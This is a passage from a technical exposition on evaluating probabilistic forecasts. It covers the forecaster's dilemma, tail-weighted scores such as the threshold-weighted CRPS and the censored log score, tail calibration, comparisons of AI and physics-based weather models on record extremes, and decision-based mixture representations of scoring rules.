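The CRPS rises by 0.00002, or 0.003%. The rise is the squared gap between the two CDFs, integrated over all values above 2.33. The gap there is at most 0.01, so its square is at most 0.0001. A forecast with the right shape and spread would have the same rise if its mean were wrong by 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.02 °C for a temperature with a standard deviation of 3 °C.

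CRPS barely separates the two forecasters even when an extreme outcome occurs. If the outcome is 10, the correct forecaster's CRPS is 9.436 and the clipped forecaster's is 9.443. The scores are almost equally bad because both forecasters gave almost no probability to values near 10.

Under the log score, by contrast, the two forecasters have identical scores until the first outcome above 2.33, because their densities are the same below that point. That outcome gives the clipped forecaster an infinite loss, which makes her average loss infinite too. The chance of this happening is 63% within 100 cases and 95% within 300.

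The 90% interval score is the same for both forecasters because their intervals end at 1.64, below the clipped part. An interval score can detect the clipping only if the correct interval extends past 2.33. The correct 99% interval ends at 2.58, while the clipped forecaster's ends at 2.33, so her expected loss is 2% higher.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

After a flood or a market crash, people ask who predicted it, so it seems natural for an evaluation to score only the cases in which something extreme happened.

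Suppose a river floods on five days out of 100. A careful forecaster gives a 50% chance of a flood on ten days with warning signs, five of which bring floods, and 0% on all other days. An alarmist gives a 100% chance every day. Each day's loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. On each of the five flood days, the careful forecaster has a loss of 0.25 and the alarmist has a loss of 0. Over all 100 days, the careful forecaster's average loss is 0.025 and the alarmist's is 0.95.

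Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that forecasts of quantities have the same problem. In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster issues the long-run distribution every time. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The researchers scored 10,000 cases, then only those with outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%:

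| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, so forecasters must choose between forecasting honestly and looking good after a disaster.

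The reason is that selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. Let w(y) be 1 if the outcome counts as extreme and 0 if it does not. Scoring only extreme cases ranks forecasters in the same order as the score w(y)·S(F, y). If the outcome has density g, the expected loss is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected loss when outcomes follow the density w(y)g(y)/∫w(z)g(z)dz. Since S is proper, the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting that density instead of g. For a standard normal outcome and a threshold of 1.64, the forecaster would report that the value is certain to exceed 1.64 and has a mean of 2.06.

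Honest forecasters also look biased in an evaluation limited to extreme outcomes. In the simulation, when the outcome was 2, the perfect forecaster's mean was 0.67 on average, so she appears to have underestimated the extremes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the shop looks only at such days, it will find that even a calibrated forecast was too low. Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the problem. In the cases where the perfect forecaster expected 2, the outcomes average 2.

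The dilemma is worst for quantities that are hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues find that when the predictable part of the outcome is large, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases. Earthquakes are among the hardest things to predict. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

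The researchers also compared four economic models' forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters change over time had the best CRPS and log score for both, but it scored worse than the simplest model on the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models appeared better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, so those scores are not a sensible measure of skill.

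### Scores that emphasise the tail

A proper alternative is to score every case but give more weight to part of the distribution. There are three common ways to do this.

**The threshold-weighted CRPS**, as described earlier, puts the weight on values of the quantity:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Unlike in the improper score, w depends on the threshold x, not on the outcome y. If w is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, an evaluator can replace every ensemble member and outcome below r with r and compute the ordinary CRPS. When the outcome stays below r, the score still penalizes the probability the forecaster gave to higher values, so an alarmist no longer avoids a penalty. In the simulation with the extremist, the perfect forecaster now has the best score, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But the score does not depend on the forecast below r, so two forecasts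 that differ only there always tie.

**The quantile-weighted CRPS** puts the weight on probability levels:

qwCRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ v(p) QS(q_p, y) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

If v is 1 for quantile levels above 0.99 and 0 below, only the highest quantiles count, and these may be far from dangerous values. In a dry August, the 0.99-quantile of a river's level may be one metre, and its error counts as much as an error of the same size during a flood. That day would add almost nothing to a threshold-weighted score for river levels above four metres.

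**The censored log score** uses the density above the threshold r and only the total probability below it. It is

- −ln f(y) if the outcome is above r, and
- −ln F(r) if it is not.

A related score, the conditional log score, is −ln[f(y)/(1 − F(r))] when the outcome y exceeds the threshold r and zero otherwise. It measures only how well the forecast describes the size of an extreme event, so a forecaster who gives a flood a one-in-a-million chance can tie with one who gives it a one-in-two chance. The censored score removes this flaw by adding the log score for whether the outcome exceeds the threshold.

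The clipped forecaster shows how much these scores help:

| Score | Correct forecaster | Clipped forecaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, above 2.33 | 0.003371 | 0.003389 | 0.5% |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS, above level 0.99 | 0.000283 | 0.000300 | 6.3% |
| Censored log score, above 2.33 | 0.055 | infinite | – |

As percentages, the increases for both versions of the CRPS are larger than 0.003%, but the absolute increase is still 0.00002. The two forecasts are identical below 2.33, so weighting doesn't change the difference between their scores for any single case, and it doesn't make these two forecasters easier to tell apart. Weighting helps when forecasters also differ in the middle of the distribution, because it removes those differences from the comparison.

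Weighted scores can also mislead when the threshold is so high that few or no outcomes exceed it. If none does, the threshold-weighted CRPS is ∫(1 − F(x))² dx above the threshold, so the forecaster with the thinnest tail scores best. With 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that no outcome exceeds 2.33, in which case the clipped forecaster beats the correct one.

Lerch and colleagues tested this with 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of that forecast and the true distribution, so the mixture had the better expected score under every proper rule. As the threshold rose, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score favoured the normal forecast more and more often. The unweighted scores avoid this problem because they have no threshold.

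Another difficulty arises when an evaluator averages over many places. A threshold-weighted CRPS counts places with highly variable rainfall much more than others, although a town with little rain has built its drains for little rain. Olafsdottir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, propose a version that adjusts for scale. Let d(a, b) be the part of the distance between a and b that lies above the threshold, and let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast. Their score is

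E[d(X, y)]/E[d(X, X′)] + ½ ln E[d(X, X′)].

It is undefined if the forecast puts no probability above the threshold, which can easily happen with a small ensemble.

All these scores require someone to choose the weights, which means judging which decisions matter. Olafsdottir and colleagues therefore recommend that the user of the forecasts choose the weights, rather than the forecaster.

### What no score can measure

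No score can assess certain properties of the tail, such as the upper endpoint, which is the highest value a quantity can reach (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019, *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*). Suppose that a river cannot rise above 5 metres under distribution A but can reach 8 metres under distribution B. Any mixture of the two has an upper endpoint of 8 metres, even if B's share is one in a billion.

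No scoring function is strictly consistent for the endpoint. Such a function would have to give a report of 5 a lower expected loss than a report of 8 under A, but a higher one under every mixture of A and B. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under A and B, so 5 still has the lower expected loss when B's share is small enough. The same argument applies to the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of ever larger values declines. Expected shortfall becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports a quantile, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under mild conditions no finite list of extra features makes the endpoint or the tail index elicitable.

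Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem either. Suppose a forecaster takes a correct normal forecast and mixes in a much heavier-tailed distribution with a weight of one in a million. Far enough into the tail, the new forecast overstates probabilities by any factor you like, but its expected log score is worse by at most 0.000001. Its expected CRPS is worse by even less if the mixed-in distribution has an ordinary scale. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper scoring rule has this weakness. Landsgesell and colleagues similarly warn users of models such as TabPFN that a small difference in expected scores does not imply similar tails.

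How much this limit matters depends on what the user needs. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that the aim is often to forecast a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and that scores can assess both. Olafsdottir and colleagues note that someone who forecasts each year's highest rainfall can collect past yearly maxima and score the forecasts against them in the usual way. The limit is serious for someone who must extrapolate far beyond the data, such as the designer of a dam that should survive a once-in-10,000-years flood.

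In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) partly get around the limit for heavy-tailed quantities such as insurance claims. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. As the sample grows and the cut-off rises, these ratios approach a simple distribution that depends only on the tail index, so an ordinary proper score can compare the tail indices that different models imply. The method scores this summary of the tail rather than the original forecast. Its theory also assumes that all observations come from the same distribution, which does not hold for daily forecasts that change with the weather.

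### Checking calibration in the tail

Calibration checks can reveal problems that an average score hides. A forecaster is *tail calibrated* at a threshold t if two things hold:

1. Outcomes exceed t as often as she says they will. The occurrence ratio, which is the number of exceedances divided by the sum of her forecast probabilities, should be close to 1.
2. Her forecasts of the size of the exceedances are calibrated. For each outcome y above t, the evaluator computes (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)), and these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

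At a threshold of 2.05, the 0.98-quantile, the clipped forecaster's occurrence ratio is 1, because she correctly gives a 2% chance of exceeding it. But half of the outcomes above 2.05 are also above 2.33, and the second check gives each of these a value of exactly 1. In 500 cases, about ten outcomes would exceed 2.05, and about five of those would have this value. The problem is therefore easy to see in a sample too small for the CRPS to show it.

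Like ordinary calibration checks, these two do not measure how informative a forecast is. The second also uses only extreme outcomes, so using it alone would recreate the forecaster's dilemma.

Forecasts can be calibrated overall but not in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a version of the "unfocused" forecaster from the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues.

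### Training models on the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues also tested whether a different training loss can improve the tail. They forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead, using the Met Office's ensemble as input. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. An extreme was any speed above 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h), about the 97.5th percentile. The three kinds of model were:

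- EMOS, a simple statistical correction that turns the ensemble's mean and spread into a normal distribution cut off at zero,
- a neural network that produces the same type of distribution, and
- a generative neural network that produces 250 sample values.

All three models were miscalibrated in the tails when the researchers trained them on the CRPS alone. The researchers trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points, and the CRPS was almost the same every time, but the first network's tail calibration ranged from reasonably good to very poor. A developer could not have told from the CRPS alone how well calibrated that network's tails were.

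The researchers then added one of two terms to the loss, multiplied by five. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 metres per second, which makes each threshold in that range count six times as much as the others. The other was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows the change in each measure on the test data, in per cent, where a positive number is an improvement:

| Model | Added term | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
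|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +0.1 | −14 | +45 |
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | +65 |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +0.3 | +10 | +49 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | +2 |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1 | +49 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | +57 |

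The threshold-weighted term cut tail miscalibration by almost half in every model and worsened the CRPS by at most 0.2%. The direct penalty cut it further for two of the models, but worsened overall performance much more. EMOS's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a low level because the model was already well calibrated overall, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. For the first neural network, the penalty mostly helped the training runs with the worst tails and sometimes made good ones slightly worse.

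A developer who cares about extremes should therefore try the threshold-weighted term first. However, the evidence comes from one variable in one country, and its 45 km/h threshold is only a strong breeze. Higher thresholds would have left too little data.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models forecast record heat, cold and wind worse than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models did better in typical conditions, according to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that for the most extreme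 events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

The study scored the forecasts on the cases in which a record occurred, which invites the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the lead researcher of the April study, examined how much this mattered. They compared HRES with three AI models on forecasts one to ten days ahead from 2022. A record was a value beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month. For every 100 records that occurred, the models produced these errors:

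| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47 | 99 | 49 | 43 | 62 | 62 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 94 | 4 | 96 | 14 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 91 | 19 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 65 | 10 | 90 | 5 |

HRES missed far fewer records than the AI models but raised far more false alarms, because it simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include a record. Developers usually train AI models of this type on squared or absolute error, so the models forecast a mean or median, which lies closer to normal conditions.

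Which type looks better depends on how the score treats the two errors. Squared error computed only on observed records ignores false alarms, and under it HRES generally won for all three kinds of record. The team also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which is consistent for the mean. For a threshold t it is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is d above the threshold and the forecast is d below it, the loss is d². If the forecast is d above and the outcome d below, the loss is 3d². A false alarm thus costs three times as much as an equally large miss, and under this score HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

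Many users would consider a missed heat record worse than a false alarm. For every 100 heat records, HRES missed 26 fewer than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. A user who takes the forecasts at face value should prefer HRES if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The user could also keep Aurora and issue a warning whenever its forecast comes close to a record.

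This second option is realistic because Aurora's forecasts contain about as much information as HRES's. The team split the threshold-weighted squared error into parts and found that most of the difference between the models came from miscalibration. They also used the relationship between forecasts and outcomes in the test data to convert each model's single-number forecasts into predictive distributions, then computed a threshold-weighted CRPS. On this score, HRES no longer led consistently, and Aurora and GraphCast were better for cold records at medium and long lead times. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method on other data and found that GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This method shows a model's potential, since it corrects errors using outcomes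 that a real user would not yet have.

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a simulated course of the weather and a mean. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included the ECMWF ensemble after an EMOS correction. Three days ahead, the results for heat were:

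| System | CRPS, improvement on the ECMWF ensemble | Squared error of the probability of a record, improvement | Records above every ensemble member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were thus about as far ahead on records as on average. They were also well calibrated in the tail. For every 100 records expected from WeatherNext 2's forecasts, 97 occurred, compared with 148 for the ECMWF ensemble and 72 for the corrected version. WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated even though its developers trained it on the CRPS, which some researchers suspect encourages overconfidence.

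The last column of the table can mislead because it counts only cases in which a record occurred. The EMOS version matches the best AI model in that column partly because it forecasts too many records.

Scores also depend on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are compared with. ECMWF's operational estimate contains 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022, and ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799. The two share 317,268 cases. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and the ECMWF ensemble gave better probabilities of a record three days ahead. The two AI systems had learned from the operational data, including its local details in mountains. Scoring against ERA5 counts those details as errors.

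Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent test than the operational estimate. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities of a record than the ECMWF ensemble, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. WeatherGen was better by 7% and 16%. These advantages are smaller than those measured against the operational estimate. The claim that physics-based models are indispensable therefore no longer holds for heat among the systems of 2022. The study did not cover cold or wind, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

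## Which decisions a score stands for: mixture representations

Scores differ on vague forecasts, narrow forecasts and missed extremes partly because they represent different decisions. Most of the scores covered so far are weighted sums of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, and they differ in the weights. Mathematicians call such a sum a mixture representation.

### One decision and its regret

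The town from the earlier example can close its floodgate for €10,000 or risk €100,000 of damage. Its regret is the extra money it loses compared with someone who knows the river level in advance and closes the gate only when the river is going to top the wall. If the town leaves the gate open and floods, it loses €100,000 where that person would have paid €10,000, so its regret is €90,000. If the town closes the gate and the river stays low, its regret is €10,000. If both make the same choice, its regret is zero.

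Dividing by €100,000 gives a regret of 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm. The town's cost ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the damage it prevents, is 0.1, so, as before, it should close the gate when the 0.9-quantile is above the wall. Let θ be the height of the wall, x the forecast of the 0.9-quantile and y the actual river level. The elementary score is

- 0.9 if x ≤ θ < y (a miss),
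- 0.1 if y ≤ θ < x (a false alarm), and
- 0 otherwise.

For a town with another cost ratio c, the relevant quantile level is α = 1 − c, and the two regrets are α and 1 − α. Using regret instead of the actual bill doesn't change how forecasters compare, because the bill under perfect foresight depends only on the river, so it is the same for every forecaster.

Ehm and colleagues describe the same loss as a bet. Suppose a gambler can bet €1 that the quantity will exceed θ, and receives €10 if it does. Missing a winning bet costs him €9 and making a losing one costs him €1, so he should bet when his 0.9-quantile is above θ.

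### Adding up decisions about a quantile

Now suppose many towns lie along the river, all with the same cost ratio but with walls of different heights. The forecast 0.9-quantile is 3.6 metres and the river reaches 4.2 metres. Towns with walls below 3.6 metres rightly close their gates, and towns with walls of 4.2 metres or more rightly leave them open. The towns in between also leave their gates open, but they flood, and each has a regret of 0.9. If the walls are spread evenly, with one unit of towns per metre of height, the total regret is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the river reaches only 3.0 metres, the towns with walls between 3.0 and 3.6 metres close their gates unnecessarily, each with a regret of 0.1, and the total is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

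These totals are the quantile scores of the forecast. In general, the thresholds between x and y contribute α each if the forecast was too low and 1 − α each if it was too high, so the sum is α(y − x) in the first case and (1 − α)(x − y) in the second. The quantile score therefore gives every threshold the same weight. The pharmacist's order works the same way because each extra dose is a separate yes-or-no decision with its own threshold.

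Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every consistent scoring function for a quantile is a sum of this kind:

S(x, y) = ∫ h(θ) · ES_θ(x, y) dθ,

where ES_θ is the elementary score at threshold θ and h(θ) is a weight that is never negative. (The weight can also sit on single thresholds.) The scoring function determines the weights uniquely. If h(θ) = 1/θ, for example, the score is the quantile score of the logarithms, and a forecast of 1 metre for a river that reaches 2 metres costs as much as a forecast of 4 metres for one that reaches 8.

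If one forecaster has a lower average elementary score for a quantile than another at every threshold, it also has a lower average score under every consistent scoring function for that quantile. Murphy diagrams show whether this condition holds.

### Means and investments

Scores for the mean have a similar representation, but with a different decision. Suppose an investor can pay a price θ for something that will be worth y. She buys if her forecast of the mean, x, is above the price. Her regret is |y − θ| if the price lies between x and y, and zero otherwise. If she forecasts 100 and the value turns out to be 130, she wrongly refuses a price of 110 and misses a gain of 20. At a price of 125, she misses a gain of only 5.

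Adding up her regret over all prices between 100 and 130 gives the area of a triangle, ½ × 30² = 450, which is half the squared error, so squared error weights all prices equally. Ehm and colleagues prove that every consistent scoring function for the mean is a weighted sum of these regrets. One of Patton's families of scoring functions gives each price θ the weight exp(aθ), which emphasises high prices if a is positive and low ones if a is negative. His forecaster with the crisis warning did better under some of these functions than under others because her information helps most with decisions at low thresholds.

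The floodgate and investment decisions differ in whether the loss from an error depends on its size. The town's damage is the same whether the river tops the wall by one centimetre or one metre, while the investor's gain or loss grows with the gap between price and value.

If the tax office takes half of any profit but allows no deduction for losses, the investor should compare the price with the 1/3-expectile, which is lower than the mean she would use without the tax. For an investment worth 0 or 300 with equal probability, the mean is 150 but the 1/3-expectile is 100. At a price of 100, she either loses 100 or keeps 100 of a 200 profit, so she breaks even on average. Expectiles have their own elementary scores and version of the theorem.

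### Yes-or-no events

A forecast of whether an event will happen is a single probability p, and its users differ only in their cost ratio c. A user acts if p is above c. Her regret is 1 − c if she doesn't act and the event happens, and c if she acts and it doesn't. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Mark Schervish (1989) showed that proper scores for such forecasts are weighted sums of these regrets over all cost ratios.

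Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, derives the weights from the decisions a person might face. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day leaves her 2 units worse off than the right choice, and getting caught without it leaves her 3 units worse off. The stakes are the sum of these, 5 units, and her cost ratio is 2/5. If she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, the weight of each cost ratio is the chance that she will face it times the average stakes when she does. The score is strictly proper if every range of cost ratios has positive weight.

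With weight w(c), a forecast p has the loss

- ∫ w(c)(1 − c) dc, with c running from p to 1, if the event happens, and
- ∫ w(c) c dc, with c running from 0 to p, if it doesn't.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score, the usual squared error for probabilities. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which is the log score for yes-or-no events. The spherical score also fits. The table shows how much weight each score gives to a cost ratio, relative to the weight it gives to 0.5:

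| Cost ratio | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

Cost ratios near 1 get the same weights as those near 0, in reverse order. Accuracy, the share of events for which the forecast was on the right side of one half, puts all its weight on a cost ratio of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities of the same event. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas give combined values from 0.55 to 0.86. Both of these are above one half, so they get the same accuracy, but someone with a cost ratio of 0.7 would act only on 0.86.

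The weights on cost ratios can decide which of two forecasters scores better. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, consider an event with a true probability of 0.25, to which model A gives 0.05 and model B gives 0.475. A has the better expected Brier score (0.2275 against 0.2381), and B has the better expected log score (0.669 against 0.787). Users who rely on A fail to act when they should if their cost ratio is between 0.05 and 0.25, and users who rely on B act when they shouldn't if theirs is between 0.25 and 0.475. At each affected ratio c, the average regret is the distance between c and 0.25. B scores worse when all ratios count equally because its error affects a slightly wider range, but A scores worse when lower ratios count more because its error affects those.

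Many users of severe weather forecasts have low ratios. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as a more typical range for such events. The Brier score gives this range about a third of the weight it gives to ratios between 0.2 and 0.8, while the log score gives it slightly more weight than that middle range.

But the log score can also penalize differences that don't affect decisions. Levinstein points out that he would pay far more for insurance if his house had a 1% chance of burning down than if it had a 0.01% chance, while the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he does. Yet if the house burns down, the log score penalizes a forecast of one in ten million by 2.3 points more than a forecast of one in a million, the same as for any other tenfold reduction in the probability.

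### World events under different weights

People who use only the popular scores often find that they rank forecasters alike. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, tested a much larger set of scores on forecasts of world events, such as changes of leader or new conflicts, which members of the public had entered on a website. They used the beta family of scores, which has the weight

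w(c) = c^(a − 1) (1 − c)^(b − 1).

This is the Brier score (up to a constant factor) for a = b = 1 and the log score for a = b = 0. When a and b are positive, the weight centres on a cost ratio of a/(a + b) and becomes more concentrated there as a + b grows.

They first compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 events. These are the ranks of four of them:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Beta score with a = 9, b = 3 |
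|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Forecaster 1 often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 and was sometimes wrong, which the log score penalizes heavily. The beta score in the last column represents people who act only when an event is about 75% likely. Across all ten forecasters, the Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this beta score and 0.15 with the log score.

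With ten people and 21 events, a few surprising outcomes could change these correlations a lot. Even so, the choice of weights does affect how forecasters rank. When Ehm and colleagues examined artificial data made to resemble these forecasts, only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters kept the same order under every possible weighting.

The second test concerned the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that an average forecast usually beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of 624 people. Under a beta score with a = 0.4 and b = 3.45, which represents cost ratios of around 0.1, it beat only 333, just over half. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it sometimes gave too low a probability to changes that did occur, and this score penalizes that error most. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend this score. It treats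 all forecasts above about 0.7 as nearly equal, so it is strictly proper only in a technical sense.

They advise settling the cost ratio first. For ratios between about 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choices within the beta family made little difference in their data. The rankings varied more at more extreme ratios, which are common in decisions about severe weather.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the beta family to score the probabilities that AI agents give at each step of a task, and describes a and b as choices about costs.

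### The CRPS counts every decision equally

The CRPS combines the two kinds of sum. The squared gap at each threshold x is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or lower?" The Brier score is a sum over all cost ratios with equal weights, so the CRPS is a sum over all thresholds *and* all cost ratios with equal weights:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ∫ R(x, c) dc dx,

where R(x, c) is the regret of a user with threshold x and cost ratio c. This user acts if the forecast probability of exceeding x is above c.

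The temperature forecast from the earlier tables gave a 4% chance of more than 13.5 °C, and the outcome was 15 °C. Users with a 13.5 °C threshold and a cost ratio c above 0.04 didn't act, and each had a regret of 1 − c. Integrating this regret over cost ratios from 0.04 to 1 gives 0.96²/2 ≈ 0.46. Doubling it gives 0.92, which is the squared gap at 13.5 °C in the earlier table.

If we instead add up the same regrets over thresholds first and then over cost ratios, we get twice the average quantile score, which is the second form of the CRPS. This works because a rule about the probability of exceeding x is also a rule about a quantile, as in the floodgate example.

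Users with equal weight can contribute unequally to the CRPS. For a correct normal forecast, users with cost ratios below 0.2 have 20% of the weight but account for only 12% of the expected CRPS. Users with ratios below 0.01 have 1% of the weight and account for 0.05%. Most of their regret comes from false alarms, which cost them very little each. This is also why clipping the forecast in the previous section barely changed the CRPS. Only users with thresholds above 2.33 and cost ratios below 0.01 would have acted differently.

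### What other scores count

The other scores based on the CDF or on quantiles use the same decisions with different weights:

| Score | Weight on thresholds | Weight on cost ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile score at level α | Equal | Only 1 − α |
| 90% interval score | Equal | Only 0.05 and 0.95, equally |
| CRPS | Equal | Equal |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Chosen by the evaluator | Equal |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS | Equal | Chosen by the evaluator |
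| Continuous ranked log score | Equal | 1/(c(1 − c)), highest near 0 and 1 |

The 0.95 in the second row can describe someone who prepares for a low value, even though few people would pay 95% of the possible damage to prevent harm from a high one. For example, a grower who covers her crop whenever the chance of frost is 5% or more leaves it uncovered only if she is more than 95% sure that the temperature will stay above freezing.

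The continuous ranked log score, or CRLS, replaces the Brier score at each threshold with the log score. Tödter and Ahrens (2012), in *Generalization of information-based concepts in forecast verification*, proposed a score of this type, and Landsgesell and colleagues include the CRLS in their benchmark. For an outcome y it is

CRLS(F, y) = −∫ ln(1 − F(x)) dx over x below y, − ∫ ln F(x) dx over x above y.

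The CRLS differs most from the CRPS for rare events. The CRPS barely separated the two earlier systems that gave a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million chance of more than 20 °C. If the temperature passes 20 °C, the CRLS separates them by about 6.9 for each degree above it. However, a single outcome outside an ensemble's range makes the CRLS infinite, because the ensemble's CDF is exactly 0 or 1 there.

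An evaluator can also choose weights for thresholds and cost ratios together. Ehm and colleagues note that this gives a large family of proper scoring rules with an economic meaning. A flood agency could count only decisions about walls three to five metres high, made by users with cost ratios between 0.05 and 0.2. At each of these heights, forecast probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 would then receive the same score, because all of these users would act on either forecast. The score is proper but not strictly proper, though giving all other decisions a small weight would make it strictly proper.

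### The log score and the bettor's wealth

The log score for a density is not a sum of this kind. Suppose it were, and the outcome is 25 °C. If some of the forecast probability moves from 12 °C to 14 °C, the log score stays the same, because the density at 25 °C hasn't changed. But the forecast chance of a temperature above 13 °C has risen, so some users who would not have prepared for one now do, and they are right to. The sum of regrets must then fall, unless those users have no weight. The same argument applies to every threshold and cost ratio, so no user could have any weight.

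This argument doesn't apply to the yes-or-no log score, because there is only one threshold and no probability elsewhere to move around. With three or more possible outcomes, proper scoring rules in general don't reduce to a simple list of elementary ones. Ehm and colleagues cite results from the 1970s which imply that, arbitrarily close to any proper score, there is one that can't be split further.

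The log score still has an economic reading, from John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from his own forecast, so that a €1 bet on an outcome he gives a probability of 0.2 pays €5. A gambler spreads all her money over the possible outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities, which maximizes the long-run growth of her wealth if those probabilities are right. If she gave this outcome a probability of 0.3 and it occurs, her money is multiplied by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The logarithm of this multiplier is the bookmaker's log score minus hers, so her average advantage in log score is the rate at which her wealth grows.

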